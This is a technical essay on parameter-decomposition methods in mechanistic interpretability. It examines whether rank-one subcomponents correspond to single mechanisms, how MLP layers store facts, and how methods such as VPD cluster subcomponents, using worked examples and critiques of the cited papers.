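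They stress that the investigation is very preliminary and the measure crude. It doesn't measure how much any interaction affects the model's output, and they say they can't yet rule out that the interactions are inherently very complicated. The formula also ignores thresholds, so two subcomponents that write to a ReLU neuron far above its threshold get a high score even though their effects simply add. It scores one pair at a time, so a hundred weak interactions at the same neuron could matter together without any of them scoring high. And if clustering joins subcomponents because they are important at the same positions, some of the pattern within components follows from the clustering itself, because the second bracket measures the same overlap.

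The strongly interacting groups inside components are the most interesting result for the size claim. The two pieces of the continuous product would appear as such a group because they write to the same neurons and matter on the same inputs, but so would several related rank-one lookups that happen to share neurons. Telling these cases apart would require ablating the pieces of a group separately, on inputs chosen so that only some of the pieces matter.

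### How a layer can store facts

Recalling stored facts is the most familiar kind of lookup. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an overview of interpretability research, describes MLP layers as the main place where models do this, and gives the example of combining a "Michael" feature with a "Jordan" feature. This is the AND case, so one read direction that adds the two features is enough, provided the threshold is above what either reaches alone.

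Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, treat a fact as a link from a key vector to a value vector, such as from a country to its capital. A layer stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other. The simplest store is a single matrix

W = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ

with one rank-one term for each fact. If the keys are perpendicular, each input uses only its own term, exactly as the size claim would have it. But with more facts than dimensions the keys have to overlap, as tokens do in an attention head, and each key also picks up some of the other values.

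Garcia and colleagues reduce this leakage with a gated MLP layer, a type common in recent language models. It computes B((Ax) ⊙ σ(Gx)), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In their construction, A and G are random, σ is the identity function, and B again contains one rank-one term for each fact. Multiplying two random projections of the key roughly squares the overlap between keys, so an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01. The number of facts the layer can hold then grows almost in proportion to its number of parameters, which is the best possible rate.

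In this layer, a fact is rank-one only in the output matrix. Every fact passes through the same two input matrices, A and G. When there are many more keys than dimensions, A and G each act as a whole, like the identity matrix in the middle of the superposition model, and no small set of their pieces belongs to one fact.

Even the rank-one terms of B might not pass a strict ablation test. In a layer with 500 dimensions, 2,000 neurons and 10,000 facts, all with random vectors, a fact's own term puts the right answer ahead of a given wrong one by about 1. The other 9,999 terms mostly cancel, so they typically shift this lead by only 0.14, as a rough estimate. An adversary that chose masks for this one input could keep only the harmful terms, which would lower the lead by about 4.5 and make the answer wrong. If it had to use the same masks for many inputs, it couldn't do this for all of them.

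Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP layer can be written exactly as a sum with one term per example, for any set of examples whose neuron patterns span all the neurons. This would hold even for a layer with random weights, so being able to write a layer as a list of lookups is no evidence that it learned one. The important quantity is how much of the output each example's own term supplies. On average, the weight on that term equals the number of neurons divided by the number of examples. With ten times as many examples as neurons, the average weight is a tenth, and the other terms must supply the rest. By the same rule, the pentagon's two dimensions and five features give a share of 40 percent.

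Giving each fact its own neurons would make the lookups much easier to separate. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a construction that assigns three neurons to each subject-answer pair. The right answer gets a score of 4 and a competing answer gets a score of 1. But with 1,000 subjects and 100 possible answers, the layer would need 300,000 neurons. Garcia and colleagues point out that models of this kind store facts at a much lower rate than language models do.

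Noise also matters, because attention passes on a slightly distorted version of the key. Garcia and colleagues found that a layer that stored every fact correctly was still unreliable inside a transformer until the right answer led the alternatives by a clear margin. This counts against lookups that distinguish many keys by small differences along one direction, like the sum x + 21y.

### What stored facts look like in trained models

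The clearest evidence of rank-one storage comes from the numpy and pandas experiment. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 subcomponents that a 12-block model needed for the two prompts. Some mattered for only one prompt, and ablating these erased that prompt's completion while leaving other text almost unchanged. Swapping write directions within two pairs of subcomponents exchanged the two completions. One pair was in the value matrix of an attention layer, and the other was in the output matrix of the MLP layer that follows it. A rank-one subcomponent can therefore perform the last step of a lookup, which maps a recognized context to a particular answer.

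They caution that short memorized sequences are easy to edit and that knowledge about the world will probably be harder. The number of subcomponents also depends on how narrow the target data is. In a smaller model, the same two prompts needed 77 subcomponents in a decomposition trained to explain only them, but 1,708 in the decomposition of the whole model. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the difference to merging. The method can combine two pieces of one matrix if they are always active together and at constant strength on the target prompts.

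This caveat also applies to the GPT-2-small evidence in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, where the data consisted of one sentence about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. The decomposition used 96 subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, one of them was active only on "Woods" and two only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name. Suppressing these directions in the original model made the right sport much less likely. For Bryant, the effect was strongest when Christensen and Riggs suppressed one direction at the first name and another at the last, probably because "Kobe" already suggests basketball. The model could still name Tiger Woods when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so these directions link the athlete to the sport but not the sport to the athlete.

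In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied many facts at once in the language model OLMo-2 7B. They split MLP matrices into rank-one pieces by pairing the main directions of the incoming activations with the main directions of the gradients at the output. They then ranked the pieces by curvature, which is how sharply the model's loss would rise if the weights changed along that piece, averaged over a large sample of text. Pieces that many inputs share score high, while pieces that matter for only a few inputs score low because the average includes many inputs that don't depend on them.

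Removing the low-curvature pieces from three layers left the model at 95 to 106 percent of its original performance on logical reasoning, but at only 74 to 86 percent on questions it had to answer from memory. When it was given a source text, it performed at 93 to 99 percent of its original level. Accuracy hardly fell on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent on the heads of companies.

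These results are consistent with rare facts depending on their own narrow directions, which is necessary for splitting the facts into separate mechanisms. They don't establish the rank of a fact, because the pieces come from a fixed set of perpendicular directions. A fact with a single read direction would be spread over many pieces unless that direction happened to match one of them. Merullo and colleagues consider memorization "likely highly distributed".

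Older evidence comes from fact editing. In 2022, Meng and colleagues changed a fact in a GPT model by adding a rank-one matrix to one MLP layer. The matrix's read direction picks out the subject, and they optimized its write direction to produce the new answer. A rank-one edit can overwrite an answer at any layer the information passes through, whatever the rank of the original lookup and wherever the model stores it, so the edit's success doesn't show that the original fact was a rank-one matrix in that layer. When Christensen and Riggs set the whole layer where editing worked best to zero in GPT-2-small, the model could still recall that Kobe Bryant plays basketball.

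## When one rank-one matrix holds several mechanisms

A mechanism may need more than one rank, but one rank can also hold more than one mechanism. Suppose an MLP layer stores the sport of three basketball players, with one rank-one term for each. The read directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ pick out the three names, and all three terms write the same direction u, which stands for basketball. Their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ + uv₃ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂ + v₃)ᵀ

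which is again a rank-one matrix. Mechanisms that share a read direction combine in the same way, since u₁vᵀ + u₂vᵀ = (u₁ + u₂)vᵀ. Two rank-one matrices add up to a matrix of rank two only if they differ in both directions.

If each text mentions only one of the players, the sum contains three mechanisms by the working test, just as the earlier matrix with read direction (1, 2) contained two. Each of the three is rank-one, as the size claim requires, but a decomposition can have fewer subcomponents than there are mechanisms.

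The shared direction doesn't have to match exactly. Take two terms of equal size whose read directions are perpendicular and whose write directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The best rank-one approximation of their sum accounts for 97.5 percent of its squared entries. For an input along either read direction, the approximation's output is off by about 16 percent of the correct output's length. Training might leave this error in place if later layers are not very sensitive to it.

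### Two roles on opposite sides of one direction

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some VPD decompositions, where certain subcomponents seemed to take part in several unrelated computations, usually two. Which computation a subcomponent took part in depended on whether the incoming activations pointed strongly along its read direction or strongly against it. These observations are little evidence of how common such subcomponents are, but they were one reason for adding a simplicity penalty to VPD.

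A nonlinearity makes such double roles possible. Suppose a piece of W_in writes to four ReLU neurons with weights 1, 1, −1 and −1, and all thresholds are zero. The neurons output 2, 2, 0 and 0 when the input's dot product with the read direction v is 2, and 0, 0, 2 and 2 when it is −2. W_out can use the two pairs of neurons for different purposes. The piece is the sum of (1, 1, 0, 0)vᵀ and (0, 0, −1, −1)vᵀ, and on every input at least one of these can be removed without effect. The VPD model uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose output is close to zero only for clearly negative inputs, which would fit with the two roles appearing at strong readings.

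The working test also splits some functions that look like a single mechanism. Two neurons compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and their pieces are never used on the same input. Both pieces serve the same purpose here, whereas those in the previous example may be unrelated. W_in has the same form in both cases, so the difference can only appear in the later layers.

### Sixty-four circuits in eight matrices

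A cleaner example is the hand-built network in Alex Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025). It combines many small circuits, each a narrow network, into one wider network, and requires that exactly one circuit run at a time.

Gibson divides D neurons in each layer into blocks of d neurons. Every input x comes with codes for two blocks, i and j, which together identify the circuit to run. The network first loads x into block i. In the next layer, the code for j adds a large negative number to every block except j, so that ReLU sets all the others to zero, and block j computes

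ReLU(W(i, j)x + b(i, j))

The next layer sends the result back to block i with a different set of weights, and later layers continue to alternate in this way. Each pair of blocks has its own weights, so the network has room for (D/d)² circuits with no interference between them. Gibson tested a similar one-layer construction with 16,384 circuits, using D = 1,024 and d = 8.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider 64 circuits, which corresponds to D = 8 and d = 1. (They give the layer width as 21. Gibson's formula, which includes space for the codes, gives 19, but the argument is the same.) Apart from the weights that handle the codes, each circuit contributes one number to a layer's matrix, the weight from neuron i to neuron j. A matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank one, so these are 64 rank-one mechanisms.

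The eight circuits that start at the same neuron fill one column of the matrix, and a matrix with a single nonzero column also has rank one. Eight such columns therefore contain all 64 circuits. Every input uses one column, because the other seven read neurons that are at zero. Splitting the matrix into eight rows works equally well. Each row holds the eight circuits that end at the same neuron, and every input uses one row, because the large negative numbers silence the neurons that the other rows write to. The minimality loss is the same for columns, rows and single entries, so this loss alone would not lead VPD to split the matrix into more than eight pieces or to choose columns over rows.

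Rank also doesn't distinguish one circuit from many when the circuits are wider. In the network that Gibson tested, 128 circuits start at each block of eight neurons. One of these circuits can have rank eight in a given layer, and all 128 together have rank at most eight because they read only eight neurons.

The construction proves that rank can stay the same while the number of mechanisms grows, but it is not evidence that this happens in trained networks. It also depends on running only one circuit at a time, and there is no reason to expect that in a language model.

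### A penalty on frequent use

Suppose that two mechanisms, A and B, add up to one rank-one subcomponent. This subcomponent is important wherever A or B is. Merging them never increases the minimality loss. If A and B are never used at the same position, the loss is the same as for two separate subcomponents. If they are sometimes used together, the loss is lower, because the merged subcomponent counts once at those positions and separate ones would count twice. The ablations don't reveal the merger either, because VPD can only scale the merged subcomponent as a whole, and it does so only where neither mechanism matters.

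Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a loss that grows slightly faster than the number of positions where a subcomponent is important. For each subcomponent c, let s_c be the sum of |g_c|ᵖ over all N positions in a batch. If every importance is either 0 or 1, this is the number of positions where c is important. The penalty is

frequency loss = (1/N) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

In a batch of 1,000 positions, one subcomponent that is important at 500 of them contributes 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,484, before division by N. Two subcomponents, each important at 250 positions, together contribute about 3,986. The minimality loss before division is 500 in both cases.

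Halving s_c lowers the logarithm by about 1, so the split reduces the penalty by roughly 1 per use, or 11 percent in this example. If the penalty were s_c squared, the split would reduce it by 50 percent. But that penalty would be very large for mechanisms used almost everywhere, such as attention to the previous token.

VPD gives the frequency loss half the weight of the minimality loss. With these weights, the split in the example reduces the combined loss from 2,742 to 2,493. But if A and B are equally frequent and at least one of them is in use at 500 positions, merging gives a lower loss than splitting once they coincide at about 44 of those positions. The penalty can therefore separate mechanisms with a shared direction only if they rarely occur together, and in the ping-pong network they never do. If all 64 circuits are equally common in a batch of 32,768 positions, the combined loss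 per position is about 7.0 for the eight columns and about 5.5 for the 64 single entries.

A mechanism's frequency alone does not cause the penalty to split it. Suppose VPD replaced one subcomponent with two copies, each responsible for half of the inputs. Each copy would need its full strength to work alone, but then the two would add up to twice the original weights. If each copy had half the strength, every input would need both. Splitting lowers the penalty only where the parts do different things, as with the two neurons that compute the absolute value, even though most people would describe that function as one mechanism.

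The result also depends on tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues advise that too low a weight on the penalty tends to produce "fewer, overly polysemantic subcomponents", each responding to several unrelated things. Raising this weight also increases the pressure to use few subcomponents, so the minimality loss may need a lower weight. Doubling the batch size acts like a somewhat stronger minimality loss, because it raises the logarithm for each regularly used subcomponent by about 1.

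### Where the logarithm comes from

Bushnaq and colleagues found this formula largely by trial and error, but they also give an argument for it based on description length. They argue that a subcomponent must be specified more precisely the more often the network uses it. They use description length again to group subcomponents.

Suppose we store the numbers in a subcomponent with b bits of precision. Rounding then changes the subcomponent by some small amount δ, which halves with every additional bit. Assume that this change has no effect where the subcomponent is unimportant, and that it adds an error of aδⁿ at every position where it is important. The total error over the batch is then s_c × aδⁿ. Keeping this below a fixed limit requires

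b > (1/n) log₂(s_c) + constant

The KL divergence usually grows with the square of a small change, so n would be 2. A subcomponent used twice as often would then need half a bit more precision. If the explanation of each position must describe every subcomponent used there, the bits for a subcomponent's precision are counted s_c times. This gives a term proportional to s_c log₂(s_c), as in the penalty.

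The argument assumes that a and n are the same for every subcomponent and position, which is unlikely in a language model, where some small errors matter much more than others. It also depends on penalising every use. If we instead listed each subcomponent once in a shared list, the penalty for each would grow only with log₂(s_c). One subcomponent used 500 times would then add about 9, and two used 250 times each would add about 16, so the same reasoning would favour merging them. The logarithm therefore reflects a preference for short explanations of individual inputs over a short list of parts.

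Bushnaq and colleagues regard rank and frequency only as proxies for simplicity. The penalty deals with one way in which rank fails to track complexity, and they say there may be others. The product lookup that reads x + 3y seems to be another, because a longer table of the same kind would need more neurons but wouldn't increase the rank of W_in. Splitting x + 3y into two separate readings wouldn't help, because the layer needs both whenever the product isn't zero. More generally, Bushnaq and colleagues note that a short description of the parameters used on an input is not the same as a short description of the computation those parameters perform.

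### Adding the conditions of use

Cao and colleagues instead define the unit as the two directions together with the gate. Under this definition, the three basketball facts can remain three mechanisms even though their matrices add up to a single rank-one matrix, because each applies to different inputs. The gate is worth stating separately because a strong signal doesn't always make a subcomponent causally important, as with the query subcomponent q:308.

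But this definition doesn't rule out mergers, because "the text names any of these three players" is also a condition of use. Ruling them out requires a restriction on the gates. In Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), the method that Cao and colleagues propose, each gate corresponds to a feature of the model's activations. Ideally, they would test how removing each feature changes the use of each component, and how removing each component changes each later feature, and then train for as few such links as possible. With 36,864 components and as many features, they would have to test about 1.4 billion pairs in every training step.

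ASPD therefore pairs each component with one feature from the start. An encoder describes an activation vector with a small number of active features, and a component is on exactly when its feature is active. The features must also reconstruct the activation vector, and each can use only one direction. If the three players' activation vectors differ, a single feature for all three would reconstruct each one poorly, so training encourages separate features. The gates should also make it harder for one component to have two roles on opposite sides of its read direction, since a feature is active only when its value is positive.

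Cao and colleagues used an intruder test to check whether components have a coherent meaning. They gave a language model judge four examples on which a component is active and one from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. This is difficult when a component has two unrelated roles, because its own examples have little in common. On one MLP output matrix of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 62 percent of the time for ASPD and 20 percent for VPD, where guessing would give 20 percent. The VPD run included the frequency penalty at its usual relative weight, so the penalty was not enough to produce coherent subcomponents on this matrix.

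This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new definition. ASPD also trains its components to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD uses only the output of the whole model. Adding that objective to VPD raised its score only to 25 percent, so most of the gap must have other causes. The gates may be one, but the methods also differ in other ways, and VPD's inventors did not tune the baseline used here.

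ASPD also drops two of VPD's requirements. Its components don't have to sum to the original weights, and the output doesn't have to stay the same when arbitrary combinations of inactive components are ablated. Cao and colleagues left these requirements out because they had mixed or negative effects in their experiments, but the requirements also rule out a decomposition with a separate component for every data point. ASPD has far too few components to do this for its training data (36,864 for two billion tokens), but it could still divide one general mechanism among many narrow features. If an ASPD component is used under a recognizable condition, that is therefore weaker evidence of a separate mechanism than it would be in a decomposition that had passed the ablation tests.

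Even a clear condition can be too broad or too narrow. In an attention head of GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues looked for a component with a specific condition, such as being active on the token after "John", but found one that is active on tokens following a name. They regard this as a mechanism that ASPD has not fully isolated. But both conditions are clear, and a component with either one fits a definition based on read direction, write direction and gate.

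## Grouping subcomponents into components, and how arbitrary the groups are

SPD and VPD return only rank-one subcomponents, so any claim that a network contains a larger mechanism depends on how a researcher groups them afterwards. In the toy models of the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues grouped them by eye. They knew what each model had to compute, so they could see, for example, that the 50 subcomponents of the compressed-computation model's output matrix belonged together. They wrote that networks with unknown mechanisms would need an explicit grouping algorithm, and the VPD paper provides one.

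### A cost in bits

The algorithm comes from a calculation in the APD paper. Suppose someone wants to record which of a network's C components matter on an input, and how much. Naming a component takes log₂(C) bits, and stating its attribution takes α bits. Two rank-one components that always appear together take 2log₂(C) + 2α bits to record separately, but only log₂(C) + 2α bits as a single component, because one name covers both. Braun and colleagues conclude that merging rank-one pieces shortens the description if they appear together often enough.

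The 2α in the description length after merging is odd, since a component has one attribution, which should take α bits whatever the component's rank. VPD keeps the formula but gives α a different meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine sending descriptions to two kinds of recipient. One receives descriptions for a whole dataset along with a dictionary of all the components, so each use of a component can be described by its index in the dictionary. The other receives the description of a single input and has no dictionary, so the message must contain the entries of every rank-one matrix the input uses. The length of that message grows with rank, and α sets how much weight it gets.

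The algorithm first rounds every causal importance to 0 or 1, with anything above 0.01 becoming 1. A group of subcomponents counts as active at a position in the text if at least one member is. For two groups i and j, the co-activation count sᵢⱼ is the number of positions where both are active, and sᵢ is the number where group i is active. With k groups, the cost of a grouping is

cost = Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

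where rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in group i, across all matrices. Two subcomponents of one matrix that share a write direction count as two here, although their sum has rank one.

Merging starts with each subcomponent in its own group and joins two groups at a time until only one is left. At each step, the algorithm ranks all pairs by how much merging them would change the objective it minimizes, then picks one at random, with a probability that falls by about 18 percent from each rank to the next. The top-ranked pair has an 18 percent chance of being picked, and the top five together have 63 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this method because always merging the top-ranked pair can lead to a dead end. When only one group is left, the algorithm returns to the step at which further merging stopped lowering the objective and keeps the groups from that step. Because the choice of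 pairs is random, two runs on the same counts can produce different groups, and no later step undoes a bad merger.

The formula that the paper prints for the change in cost seems to contain a slip. It multiplies the merged group's cost by sᵢⱼ, the number of positions where both groups are active. But a merged group is active wherever either of its parts is, which is at sᵢ + sⱼ − sᵢⱼ positions. Taken literally, the printed formula would make it most attractive to merge subcomponents that never coincide. The paper's rule for choosing α also follows only from the corrected count. Take two equally frequent subcomponents, and let c be the share of one's active positions at which the other is active too. Merging them lowers the cost if

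α < c/(1 − c) × log₂(k)/2

With 10,000 groups, an α of 1 merges two subcomponents that coincide at more than 13 percent of their positions. An α of 10 requires 60 percent, and an α of 60 requires 90 percent. The required share also depends on the number of groups. With a million groups, an α of 10 requires only 50 percent, so the same two subcomponents could merge in a large decomposition but stay separate in a small one.

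### An example with four subcomponents

Take a sample of 22 positions and four subcomponents. A and B are both important at positions 1 to 10, C at positions 11 to 20, and D at positions 13 to 22. A and B always coincide, while C and D coincide at eight of their ten positions. If α is 1 and the groups are AB and CD, the first is active at 10 positions and the second at 12, so the cost is 10 × (1 + 2) + 12 × (1 + 2) = 66. The other costs follow in the same way:

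| Grouping | α = 0.25 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separate | 90 | 120 | 480 |
| AB, C, D | 57.5 | 87.5 | 447.5 |
| AB, CD | 33 | 66 | 462 |
| ABCD | 22 | 88 | 880 |

At α = 1, the optimal grouping has two components of rank two. At α = 10, C and D become separate rank-one components, and at α = 0.25 all the subcomponents merge into one component. The choice of α therefore determines whether C and D count as evidence for a mechanism of rank two.

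A and B stay together at any α above zero that still allows separate groups, because merging subcomponents that always coincide doesn't change the α term and leaves one fewer component to name. Braun and colleagues say that all components become rank-one as α grows without limit, but this is true only if no two subcomponents always coincide. A group that appears at every α is better evidence for a higher-rank mechanism than one that appears only in a certain range of α.

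Two subcomponents that are active almost everywhere will usually coincide by chance, so even perfect co-activation is weak evidence that they belong together. The cost function does not correct for this. The two subcomponents behind previous-token attention in the VPD model, q:316 and k:329, are each important so often that they must coincide on at least 96.5 percent of tokens. With 10,000 groups, any α below about 360 would merge two subcomponents this frequent, even if they were unrelated. These two do work as a pair, but the evidence for that comes from attention scores and ablations.

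*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes a method that corrects for subcomponents being important together by chance. It measures the Pearson correlation between the importances of two subcomponents, which is about zero if they are unrelated, even when both are frequent. It then links correlated subcomponents in a graph and divides the graph into clusters. The method recovered the known circuits of synthetic models. In small language models, it produced clusters that span several layers and whose example texts suggest functions such as tracking verb tense. The paper presents these clusters as hypotheses for later causal tests, which is reasonable for any grouping based on correlation.

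### What is arbitrary about a group

The basis within a group is one arbitrary choice. If several subcomponents of one matrix are needed together, many other sets of rank-one matrices have the same sum. This matters only if someone interprets the subcomponents separately rather than just their sum. For the VPD model, Bushnaq and colleagues had another language model write a short label for each of the 10,000 most frequently important subcomponents. If two of these belong to one component of rank two, their labels describe just one of many pairs of rank-one matrices that have the same sum.

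The basis can also affect whether the pieces end up in the same group, as in the made-up weekday rotation. If all seven days are equally common, each piece is active on six days and both are active on five, so c is 5/6. With 10,000 groups, the algorithm merges them for any α below about 33. If Saturday and Sunday each make up 30 percent of the examples, each piece is inactive on a different one of those two days. Each is active on 70 percent of the examples and both are active on 40 percent, so the algorithm merges them only for α below about 9. At α = 20, the same rotation would be one rank-two component in the first dataset and two rank-one components in the second.

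The boundary between groups therefore depends on the data as well as on α. It also depends on the rounding threshold. With VPD's threshold of 0.01, the clustering treats a subcomponent with an importance of 0.02 as fully active, even though that importance allows VPD to scale it down to 2 percent of its strength. Mayner tested the threshold's effect on 20 decompositions of toy models, 15 made with SPD and 5 with VPD, in an informal, undated report, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*. Mayner used the adjusted Rand index, on which 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, to compare the groups with labels derived from the models' parameters. Co-activation scored 0.76 with the threshold at 0.01, 0.98 at 0.1, and 0.99 without rounding.

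The 95 percent interval for the gap between 0.76 and 0.99 is 0 to 0.68, so the threshold probably matters a great deal in some of these models and hardly at all in others. The test is also easier than the task VPD's algorithm has to perform. Mayner supplied the correct number of groups, which VPD has to infer from α. Mayner also excluded the output matrices of the VPD models because their write directions did not line up well enough with individual features. Earlier work with SPD had found a high-rank component in those matrices.

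Co-activation can also do no better than chance, as happened on 27 artificial decompositions that Mayner constructed with known groups. A measure that compares how the subcomponents change the network's output scored 0.36 on these decompositions but was at chance on the 20 toy models. Mayner treats the artificial cases as a check on the measures, not as evidence about which is better in general.

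On the VPD language model, where the correct groups are unknown, Mayner compared groupings by their effects. In one example, removing the co-activation groups selected for closing a parenthesis lowered the log-probability of the parenthesis by 18.3, while removing the groups formed using two gradient-based measures lowered it by only 4.7 and 5.7. Mayner recommends keeping co-activation, partly because of such results. But in the tests on closing brackets and quotation marks, removing the co-activation groups also disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text much more, as one would expect if those groups contained more than the relevant mechanism.

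A third difficulty is that the algorithm puts each subcomponent in exactly one group, even if it takes part in several mechanisms. The query subcomponent q:308, for instance, has two main partners that matter on different tokens. A simplified version shows what the cost does in such a case. Suppose that q is important at 100 positions, a at 50 of these and b at the other 50. Let L stand for log₂ k, and ignore the small changes in k when groups merge:

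- All three separate: 200L + 200α
- q with a, and b alone: 150L + 250α
- All three together: 100L + 300α

Putting all three together gives the lowest total if α is less than L, and keeping all three separate does if α is greater than L. Joining q with only one partner is never the single best option. The natural description has one component for q and a and another for q and b. Its total would be 100L + 200α, which is lower than for any of these three groupings, but q would count twice, so the components would no longer add up to the original weights. Dividing q's weights between the two components wouldn't help, because each partner needs q at full strength.

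This is a good reason to treat q, a and b as three interacting rank-one mechanisms. The conflict arises only when a component is supposed to contain everything that works together on an input.

### Two pieces that cancel

Even with a perfect clustering algorithm, grouping after training would not be neutral, because the ablation tests have already treated each subcomponent as a separate unit. Suppose that on certain inputs, subcomponent P adds 5 to an output number and subcomponent Q subtracts 5. On other inputs, the network needs both. If the ablation masks are m_P and m_Q, the output on the first kind of input is off by

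5(m_P − m_Q)

VPD varies the two masks independently, so the pair can be any point in the square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The error is zero only on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At (1, 0), which keeps P and removes Q, the output is off by 5. If P and Q formed one component with a single mask, only points on the diagonal would be possible and the output would never change.

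Training with rank-one subcomponents therefore marks P and Q as important on inputs where a rank-two component would be unimportant. Under the simplified loss used earlier, with random masks and a minimality weight of 0.003, P and Q each get an importance of 0.999. Grouping them afterwards doesn't correct this, because a group counts as active whenever any member is active. Bushnaq and colleagues call this assumption somewhat conservative. If the members of a group can be ablated in any combination, the whole group can be ablated too, but P and Q show that a group can sometimes be ablated as a whole when some combinations of its members can't.

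How often this happens depends on where the two pieces are. If P and Q belong to the same matrix and have the same write direction, their sum is a single rank-one matrix whose read direction is perpendicular to the inputs on which they cancel, and training can find that piece instead. If their write directions differ, their outputs can cancel only in later layers, though a different basis may still solve the problem. But a change of basis can't move weights from one matrix to another, so if an attention layer adds a vector to the activations and the next MLP layer removes it, both pieces will have to count as important on every input where this happens. The problem is therefore most serious for components that span several layers.

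Whether this is a flaw is debatable. Braun and colleagues deliberately defined inactive components strictly, so that two active components that cancel each other would not count as inactive. A researcher tracing how a network writes a piece of information and then erases it will want to see both steps. But if P and Q are just two arbitrary directions of one map, listing both lengthens the description for no reason. The ablation test alone can't distinguish these cases. The test also gets stricter as rank grows. For a mechanism of rank 50, the masks of the separate pieces fill a 50-dimensional cube, while the mask of a single component would still cover only a line.

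Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future methods could cluster subcomponents during training and use the groups found so far to choose which ablations to test. This would remove the extra strictness, but it could also hide mistakes. If training grouped two unrelated mechanisms early on, it would always scale them by the same factor, so no ablation would show that the network can do without one of them. Such a method would still have to split its groups occasionally and test the members separately.

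### Mechanisms spread over several positions

VPD's clustering counts co-activation only at the same position in the text, which Bushnaq and colleagues list as a limitation. In an induction head, the query piece may be important at the second "Anna" in a text and the key piece at the earlier "Berg". Their co-activation count can be zero even if neither is ever used without the other. Merging them directly would then raise the clustering loss by α times the total number of positions where they are important, so the merge would not help at any positive α. This is how the building claim described at the beginning fails in practice.

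Counting co-activation over whole texts would group too many subcomponents together. If a subcomponent has an independent 1 percent chance of being important at each position, it will be important somewhere in more than 99 percent of 512-token texts, so almost any two such subcomponents would seem to belong together. A better method would use the attention pattern to compare a query piece at one position with the key pieces at the positions it attends to.

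Bushnaq and colleagues also say they did not sweep α very carefully, and that the components they report may not be the best grouping. One of them chose the clustering for the paper partly by trying different versions. The number and size of these components therefore do not measure how many mechanisms the model has or their ranks.

### Leaving the pieces ungrouped

Bushnaq and colleagues say that tuning α was not a priority because the individual subcomponents were already fairly interpretable. They rarely used clustering in their analyses. This is convincing as a practical answer, because they explain attention and bracket closing in terms of specific subcomponents and their interactions, and ablating one of these subcomponents tests the explanation directly, without any grouping.

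It is weaker evidence about whether a subcomponent is a whole mechanism, because a subcomponent can have a coherent label and still be only part of one, as either piece of the weekday rotation would be. Detecting this requires comparing subcomponents with each other, and labelling them one at a time doesn't do that.

### Learning blocks of higher rank directly

Instead of grouping rank-one pieces, a method could learn components of higher rank from the start, as L3D does. Multilinear algebra has studied a related problem, decomposing a tensor into low-rank blocks. A third-order tensor is a stack of matrices, and here each matrix in the stack could describe the weights that one input uses. Tensorlab's *Decomposition in multilinear rank-(L_r,L_r,1) terms*, a page from the manual of a software package, writes such a tensor as

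T = Σᵣ (AᵣBᵣᵀ) ∘ cᵣ

Aᵣ and Bᵣ each have Lᵣ columns, so the block AᵣBᵣᵀ has rank Lᵣ. The vector cᵣ has one entry for each matrix in the stack, and the symbol ∘ means that the block appears in every matrix, multiplied by the corresponding entry. In this application, cᵣ would record how strongly each input uses the block.

The same tensor is also a sum of rank-one terms, with Lᵣ terms for each block. The terms from one block share the vector cᵣ, so they are used on the same inputs and always in the same proportion. Clustering by co-activation searches for an approximate version of this pattern. To convert the rank-one format back into blocks, Tensorlab requires the user to supply the list of ranks, which determines which columns belong together.

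The tensor determines the blocks uniquely if the columns of all the Aᵣ together are linearly independent, so are those of all the Bᵣ, and no two of the vectors cᵣ are proportional. Each block is then fixed except for its scale, which cᵣ can absorb, and only the basis inside it remains free.

For example, suppose one block copies the first two of three coordinates and another copies the third. One input uses them with strengths 2 and 1, and a second input uses both with strength 1. The two matrices in the stack are diagonal, with entries 2, 2, 1 and 1, 1, 1. Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives a matrix with eigenvalues 2, 2 and 1. The eigenvectors for 2 form a plane, and those for 1 form a line. This separates the rank-two block from the rank-one block, but it doesn't single out any direction within the plane. One of Tensorlab's algorithms computes the blocks from eigenvalues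 this way.

Where these conditions hold, the boundary between blocks doesn't depend on a parameter like α, and the only freedom left is the harmless one. But the conditions rule out superposition, because they require the blocks' ranks to sum to no more than either dimension of the matrix. For rank-one terms, a 1977 theorem by Joseph Kruskal gives a weaker condition. Each of the three sets of vectors has a largest number n such that any n vectors in the set are linearly independent. A decomposition into R terms is unique if these three numbers add up to at least 2R + 2.

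In the five-feature superposition model, the compressing matrix just meets this condition. Its write directions lie in a plane and contribute 2, its read directions contribute 5, and the usage vectors contribute 5 if they are linearly independent, for the required total of 12. If five terms instead read and write along the corners of the pentagon, as in the attempt to split the identity matrix by feature, the total is at most 2 + 2 + 5 = 9, so the theorem gives no guarantee. This fits SPD's results, in which it recovered the five columns of the compressing matrix but no separate piece of the identity for each feature.

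These theorems are harder to apply to a trained network because they assume that the whole tensor is known. A network has only one weight matrix in each place, and the decomposition has to find which part of it each input uses. L3D avoids this problem by working with gradients, which researchers can compute for every input. But in the block model, inputs can change only the strength of a block, whereas in the rank-five toy circuits, the gradients for a single group of features also change direction from input to input. The uniqueness result therefore doesn't carry over directly.

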